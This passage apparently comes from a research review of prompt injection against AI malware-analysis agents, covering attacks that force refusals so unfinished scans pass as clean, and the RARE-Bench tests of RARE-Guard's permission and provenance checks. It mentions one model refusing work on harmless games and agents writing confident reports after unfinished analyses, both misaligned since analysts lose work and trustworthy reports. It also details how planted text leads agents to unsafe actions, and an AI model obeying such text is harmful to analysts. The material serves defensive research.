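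An agent that stops halfway has given no verdict on the file and may not even have seen the malicious code. But a badly designed scanner can treat an unfinished analysis as a clean result, for example by blocking files only when the model reports malware. An attacker could then get a file through by making the agent stop, without having to trick it into calling the file harmless.

Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) recommends treating a missing verdict as "a signal, not a pass". If a scanner refuses to analyse a file, the file should be examined further, even when the model's own safety rules caused the refusal.

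Safety refusals are a particular problem because an attacker can exploit them without getting the model to obey. If a file contains a forbidden request, the model may correctly decline it and then fail to examine the rest of the file. Training a model to ignore instructions in files doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the model can refuse because of the text's subject, no matter who wrote it.

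An analysis can also stop without an attack, as when analyses ran out of budget in the Reveree study or Astra refused to work on harmless games in SRE-Bench. A stopped analysis therefore doesn't prove an attack, but it is a reason to look more closely.

It can still be a useful warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company scans 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. The analysis stops early for 1% of the harmless files and 20% of the malicious ones:

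- Harmless files: 9,900 × 0.01 = 99
- Malicious files: 100 × 0.20 = 20

About one in six of the 119 stopped files would be malicious, compared with one in 100 overall. If the company treated them all as clean, it would let 20 malicious files through. Sending all 119 to another scanner or a person would mean extra work on 99 harmless files, which seems justified.

The warning is useful only if malicious files stop the analysis more often than harmless ones do. If a model often refuses ordinary security work, a refusal is weaker evidence that a file is malicious. Giving vetted users access to a less restricted model could therefore make refusals rarer and more informative.

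An analysis that ends early but still produces a confident report is harder to notice. Some agents in the study by Doria and colleagues wrote such reports even though nobody had tried to mislead them. Gaslight's messages could lead to a similar result if an agent examined only part of the file. A scanner should therefore use ordinary software to record which parts of a program the agent examined, rather than rely on the agent's statement that it has finished.

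### When the message gives the malware away

A message to an AI analyst has to be readable, so defenders can see it too. Fetterman argues that such text is therefore always detectable, and Talos searches for it to find new malware.

Models can use this clue too. In the test with security alerts, Gemini 4 classified cases with planted text as malicious, so the text hurt the attacker. The three cases that Flash-Lite kept open may be another example, but they could also be chance, since about 10% of verdicts changed anyway.

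"Always detectable" is a little too strong in practice. A search for a known phrase would have caught the nine scripts that copied FRUITSHELL's comment, but an attacker can reword the message. Some text aimed at AI agents is also innocent, since a software maker might use a notice like the ones SRE-Bench tested to ask agents not to reverse-engineer a program. So a message to an AI is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the program is malicious.

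Conventional tools are another safeguard, since they don't follow instructions in a file. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis that calls Hades's planted text "not a magical bypass". Rules that search for known patterns still work, as do tools that watch a program's behaviour. But these tools can miss malware for reasons unrelated to the planted text, as VirusTotal's scanners did with Gaslight. Apple's rule for Gaslight matched only that exact file, so even a slightly altered copy would have escaped it.

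SentinelLABS advises anyone building AI analysis tools to treat the contents of a sample as adversarial input, never as instructions. Developers can't guarantee that a model will do this, but they can prevent a sample from giving an agent more permissions or turning an unfinished analysis into a clean result.

SentinelLABS also tells developers to be ready to keep hostile content from reaching the model at all. This is practical when conventional tools can examine the file or a person can take over, but always doing it would deprive the model of some of its best clues. A scanner that withholds a suspicious message from the model should save it for a human analyst.

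## RARE-Bench: measuring when a binary's contents mislead the analysis

Skynet and Gaslight show what attackers want planted text to do, but not how often it works. Santos-Grueiro's *When Binaries Talk Back* (July 2026) measures this with RARE-Bench, a collection of harmless programs built for the purpose. The paper also tests RARE-Guard, a set of controls that limit how far a program's contents can influence the analysis.

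Santos-Grueiro mainly argues that a tool can extract text correctly and the analysis can still go wrong, because the system gives the text a role that isn't justified. Suppose a photo editor contains an unused label, `upload_contacts`, for a feature that the programmers never built. Ghidra's accurate report of the label is good evidence that the file contains those characters, but it doesn't prove that the editor uploads anyone's contacts. If the agent reports that it does, a better decompiler would not have prevented the error, because Ghidra made no mistake.

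RARE stands for Representation-Confusion Attacks in Reverse Engineering, Santos-Grueiro's name for attacks that cause this kind of error.

### Instructions, evidence and old guesses

An agent can mistake text in a binary for an instruction. Suppose the photo editor has a help message that advises users to delete an old settings file. If the agent reads the message and asks to delete that file from the analyst's computer, it has treated advice for the editor's users as an order from the analyst.

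Repeated text can pass for independent evidence, as when the agent treats `upload_contacts` as three findings because three tools list it.

An agent can mistake its own earlier guess for an established fact. For example, it notes on Monday that the editor might contact an update server, then reads that note on Tuesday and reports that the editor does contact one, though it has found no new evidence.

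Assistants with long-term memory have the same problem. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an assistant that reads an untrusted document claiming that its user prefers to share information publicly. The assistant saves this as a preference and later tells the user in another session, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

These errors don't require an attacker, since the photo editor's programmers meant no harm, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. *ALIBI* (2026) reports that false claims inside real malware swayed leading models even though the claims contained no instructions, and that telling a model to verify such claims only partly helped. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School misled an agent with text compiled into a program, as described in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026). *Investigating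 Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) reports their later finding that filtering out suspicious text is not enough.

### Programs that behave alike but read differently

With real malware, it is hard to tell whether planted text caused a model's mistake. Santos-Grueiro therefore wrote small C programs for Linux, such as parsers for settings files, and compiled several versions of each.

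| Version | What it contains | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The ordinary program | Shows what the model does without planted text |
| Control | Extra harmless text in a similar place | Shows whether any extra text disturbs the model |
| Adversarial | Text or other data meant to cause one particular error | Measures the attack |
| Positive control | Proper evidence for a true claim | Shows whether the controls reject good findings |

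For a fixed set of test inputs, the clean, control and adversarial versions must produce the same output, end in the same way and have the same side effects. If a model describes the adversarial version as more dangerous, the program's behaviour in these tests can't be the reason.

The match isn't perfect, because changing a program's text also shifts other parts of the compiled file. The adversarial and control versions differed from the clean ones by about 2,900 to 6,700 bytes. The comparison is therefore between two complete files as the tools present them, rather than one file with and without an added sentence.

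Santos-Grueiro began with an exploratory study of 30 programs and four models, totalling 11,520 model calls. Its results were weak. Without protection, planted text raised the rate of the intended error by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 9.6, so there may have been no effect. Fewer than a third of the response pairs had two responses clear enough to score. Santos-Grueiro also decided exactly which errors to count only after collecting the responses, though before analysing them.

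This study shows developers that a safety check can run every time and still catch nothing. The most heavily protected setup included a program that checked the model's answers, but the program corrected none of the 28 errors that reached it. In 25 cases it checked a different part of the answer from the one with the error, and in the other three it never checked the relevant field.

### A permission check outside the model

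For the main test, Santos-Grueiro wrote 20 new programs and set the scoring rules in advance. Two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, analysed each program, giving 40 cases per condition. In the adversarial versions, the planted text was meant to make the model propose an unsafe action.

| Condition | Unsafe action proposed | Unsafe action authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Clean program | 0 of 40 | – |
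| Adversarial program, contents mixed into the prompt | 35 of 40 | – |
| Adversarial program, contents presented only as data | 15 of 40 | 0 of 15 |

The models never proposed the action on their own, so the planted text very probably caused the 35 proposals. Presenting the program's contents as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, reduced the number to 15.

RARE-Guard's permission check stopped all 15. The model can't run a tool itself, so it fills in a request that names the tool, the settings, the purpose and the records behind the request. Ordinary software then compares the request with what the analyst has allowed. For example, it blocks requests to open a general command line or to contact a network address that came from the file.

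The check is a little like a company rule that an employee can prepare a payment but only a manager can approve it. A forged invoice may fool the employee, but the payment still needs approval. Similarly, the software only has to establish whether the analyst permitted the action, so it doesn't have to recognise attacks or suspicious sentences. The NCSC recommends this kind of limit.

A check that refused everything would also have stopped the 15 unsafe actions, so Santos-Grueiro tested whether the permission check allowed legitimate work by having the analyst make a matching request. The software authorised the request in all 40 cases, but the models completed the analyst's task properly in only 8.

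Since the software follows fixed rules, it would refuse the same 15 requests every time, but the rules may not cover every harmful request an attacker might cause. As with CaMeL, planted text can still influence which permitted steps the model takes and what it writes about the file.

### One label seen through three tools

The permission check controls actions. RARE-Guard uses two further checks for the claims in the agent's report.

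The software first checks whether the evidence is the right kind for the claim. A text string can prove that the text is in the file. A claim about what the program *can* do may need reachable code as evidence, and a claim about what it *did* may need a record from a run. If the evidence is inadequate, the software keeps the claim but marks it as a hypothesis or as insufficiently supported.

This leaves the problem of repetition. Suppose the photo editor has reachable code that refers to `upload_contacts`, so the reference passes as the right kind of evidence, though the code never uploads anything. The agent uses three tools: Ghidra, a scripting interface to Radare2 called r2pipe, and the analysis toolkit angr. Each one reports the same reference. Suppose also that the software requires two pieces of evidence before it accepts a claim:

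- Counting each tool's record separately: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it accepts the claim.
- Counting each origin once: all three records come from one place in the file, so the total is 1, and it does not accept the claim.

If the analyst then ran the editor in a virtual machine and recorded an upload, that record would have a different origin and could count as a second piece of evidence. RARE-Guard prevents one observation from counting three times, but it doesn't discard the tools' records or treat them as false.

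Santos-Grueiro tested this on 40 draft reports in which several records from the same origin supported a false claim. The software validated 23 of the false claims when it counted the records separately, and none when it grouped them by *provenance*, or where each came from. Both methods validated all 40 true claims in the positive controls.

Santos-Grueiro ran both methods on the same drafts, so differences between model runs can't explain the result. In a further check, every record got its own made-up origin. Grouping then changed none of the 384 decisions, which confirms that the improvement came from knowing the true origins.

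The overall gain was much smaller. Across eight test conditions, grouping raised the share of responses that were both correct and safe from 41% to 48%. A response had to complete the analyst's task to count, and the models often failed to do so for reasons unrelated to repeated evidence.

### Why the model doesn't keep the records itself

A medical study suggests that telling the model the three records have one source would not always be enough. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 papers about three treatments. The model correctly identified which of two papers came from a separate clinical trial in all ten attempts for each treatment. But when it had to weigh the evidence in separate calls, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support all five times for each treatment.

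An explicit instruction to group papers by trial cut the error rate from four in five to zero in two later examples. Results for the other, smaller models were mixed.

Instructions are riskier when the material comes from an attacker. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even if nothing confirms the claim. Anyone who controls the text can therefore make their evidence seem more trustworthy by naming a better source. A label such as "confirmed by Ghidra" provides no support for a finding if the binary's author can write it.

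RARE-Guard keeps the origin of each observation in a separate record that the model can't edit. The model receives a reference number for each observation and cites those numbers in its report, and the software uses them to look up the origins. If the model cites a number that doesn't exist, the software does not validate the claim.

### Combining real tools

The next test used actual output from Ghidra, r2pipe and angr on 16 more programs, with the same two models. When the models combined all three tools' output in one report, counting the records separately validated the false claim in all 32 cases. Grouping the records by provenance validated none of the false claims and again kept all 32 true ones.

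In half of these cases, the three tools had reported the same location in the file, so grouping the records by location was enough. In the other half, the records pointed to different locations but came from one earlier source, like two news articles based on the same press release. Grouping by location alone validated all 16 of these false claims. The software caught them only when it also traced each record back through the steps that had produced it.

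With just one tool, the models never gathered enough evidence to validate the false claim. But some tools also provided too little support for true claims, so these results don't show that using fewer tools is always safer. Ghidra's records alone were enough to validate all 16 true claims, while r2pipe's were enough for 9 and angr's for 5. Ghidra alone did as well as the combined report with grouping, but this part of the test covered only eight programs.

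Comparing tools can also catch errors. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a system in which agents using four different tools review one another's findings on Mac malware. In one run, Radare2 misread a slash in a web address as an underscore, and Ghidra's output exposed the mistake. This works because the tools tend to make different errors. It doesn't work for a planted string, because every tool can read the string correctly and none can detect that it is misleading.

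Agreement between models can be just as misleading. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes ten AI reviewers unanimously confirming a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Another agent disproved the claim by compiling the library and testing it. That case involved source code and no attacker, but it is another reason to confirm findings by running the program, as SLYP does.

Grouping did not remove ordinary mistakes. In the combined reports, the software validated the false claim in 6 of 32 cases on clean programs and 4 of 32 on controls, both with and without grouping. Something other than counting one origin several times caused these errors.

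Santos-Grueiro also found that false claims could bypass the checks through a free-text field in the models' answers. In all 32 cases with repeated evidence, that field contained the false claim even though it had not passed the checks, so an analyst reading the answer would still have seen it. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having ordinary software write the final report using only the claims that passed. This makes the report more rigid, because any free text that can state a finding must also pass the checks.

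In this setting, the planted instructions reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The same two models had proposed an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases in the earlier test. The programs, the prompts and the way the tools presented the text had all changed, so it is hard to say which change mattered. The earlier result is evidence that such attacks can work very well, but it is not a general success rate. The permission check had nothing to stop in this test, so the test provides no further evidence that the check works.

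### Old guesses are the least tested

RARE-Guard's control for old guesses saves each claim with its status and origin. If the agent stored "the editor might contact an update server" as a hypothesis, it gets the note back as a hypothesis. To upgrade it, the agent has to provide new evidence beyond the note itself, and that evidence has to pass the same checks that apply to any other claim.

In 8 of the test's 16 cases, the models asked for a false claim to be saved as validated. The evidence check downgraded those eight, and the software stored all 16 as hypotheses from an untrusted source. When the models later retrieved the notes without new evidence, they never tried to treat them as established, even when the notes were plain text without their labels.

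This is reassuring about the two models, but it also means the control never had to block an upgrade. The task was also short, and the models retrieved each note soon after writing it. An agent that summarises its own summaries over several days has more chances to drop a word like "might".

He and Yu tested a similar control for assistants' memories on 24 handwritten cases. The control released none of the 19 unsupported statements without a qualification and allowed all five supported ones, whereas a simple memory without the checks released all 19 unsupported statements. But they tested the rules on prepared inputs, not on a working assistant, so their result doesn't fill the gap.

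### When counting once is too strict

Grouping evidence can also throw away useful information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, studied reports that are each right 65% of the time. They calculated how much three agreeing reports from one source should count, depending on how strongly the reports' errors are linked. Starting from even odds, their figures give these probabilities that the reports are right:

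| Link between the reports' errors (correlation) | Three reports are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 reports | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 report | 65% |

Counting the source once always gives 65%, which is right only for exact copies. When Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once, both followed the rule almost perfectly across all 744 cases with independent errors, which moved their answers further from the correct probability.

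When three tools copy a string from the same place, counting it as one observation is clearly right. This is less clear when the tools have to interpret what they read. If Ghidra and angr separately work out that a function compares two numbers, their agreement makes a decompilation error less likely, even though they read the same bytes. RARE-Guard would still count this as one observation. Its perfect score on true claims doesn't show how often this would matter, because Santos-Grueiro meant the programs in those cases to contain enough evidence.

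An overly strict check does fairly little harm in malware analysis, because a claim that fails it stays in the report as a hypothesis. An analyst can then look for better evidence, for example by running the program.

RARE-Guard can also be too lenient. Two records with different origins are not necessarily independent, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, and in a binary the same person may have written both. Provenance grouping removes only the dependencies that the system has recorded, so it can't detect that an attacker planned two separate parts of a file to support the same false conclusion.

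### Small programs and short tasks

All the programs were synthetic and harmless, so Santos-Grueiro knew the right answer in every case. But real malware is larger, often obfuscated, and written by people who can adjust their text after seeing how an analysis system responds. The results don't show how common such attacks are or how often they succeed against commercial scanners.

The main tests also used only two models, and both are now behind the best available. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 resist prompt injection much better, so they would probably propose the unsafe action less often. It is harder to say whether they would also repeat false claims less often, because prompt injection tests mostly measure whether a model obeys injected instructions.

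RARE-Guard's evidence checks work only if every tool records where its output came from and the system preserves those records. Many existing agents just paste the output into the prompt as text, so later software can't reliably determine which statements came from the same part of the file.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments used a fixed list of tools and at most a few steps. They did not include open-ended agents, which choose their own tools, write their own scripts and may work for hours. Such an agent might write a script that combines strings from several parts of a binary, save the result and read it back the next day. To trace a claim based on that result, RARE-Guard would need a record of everything the script had read.
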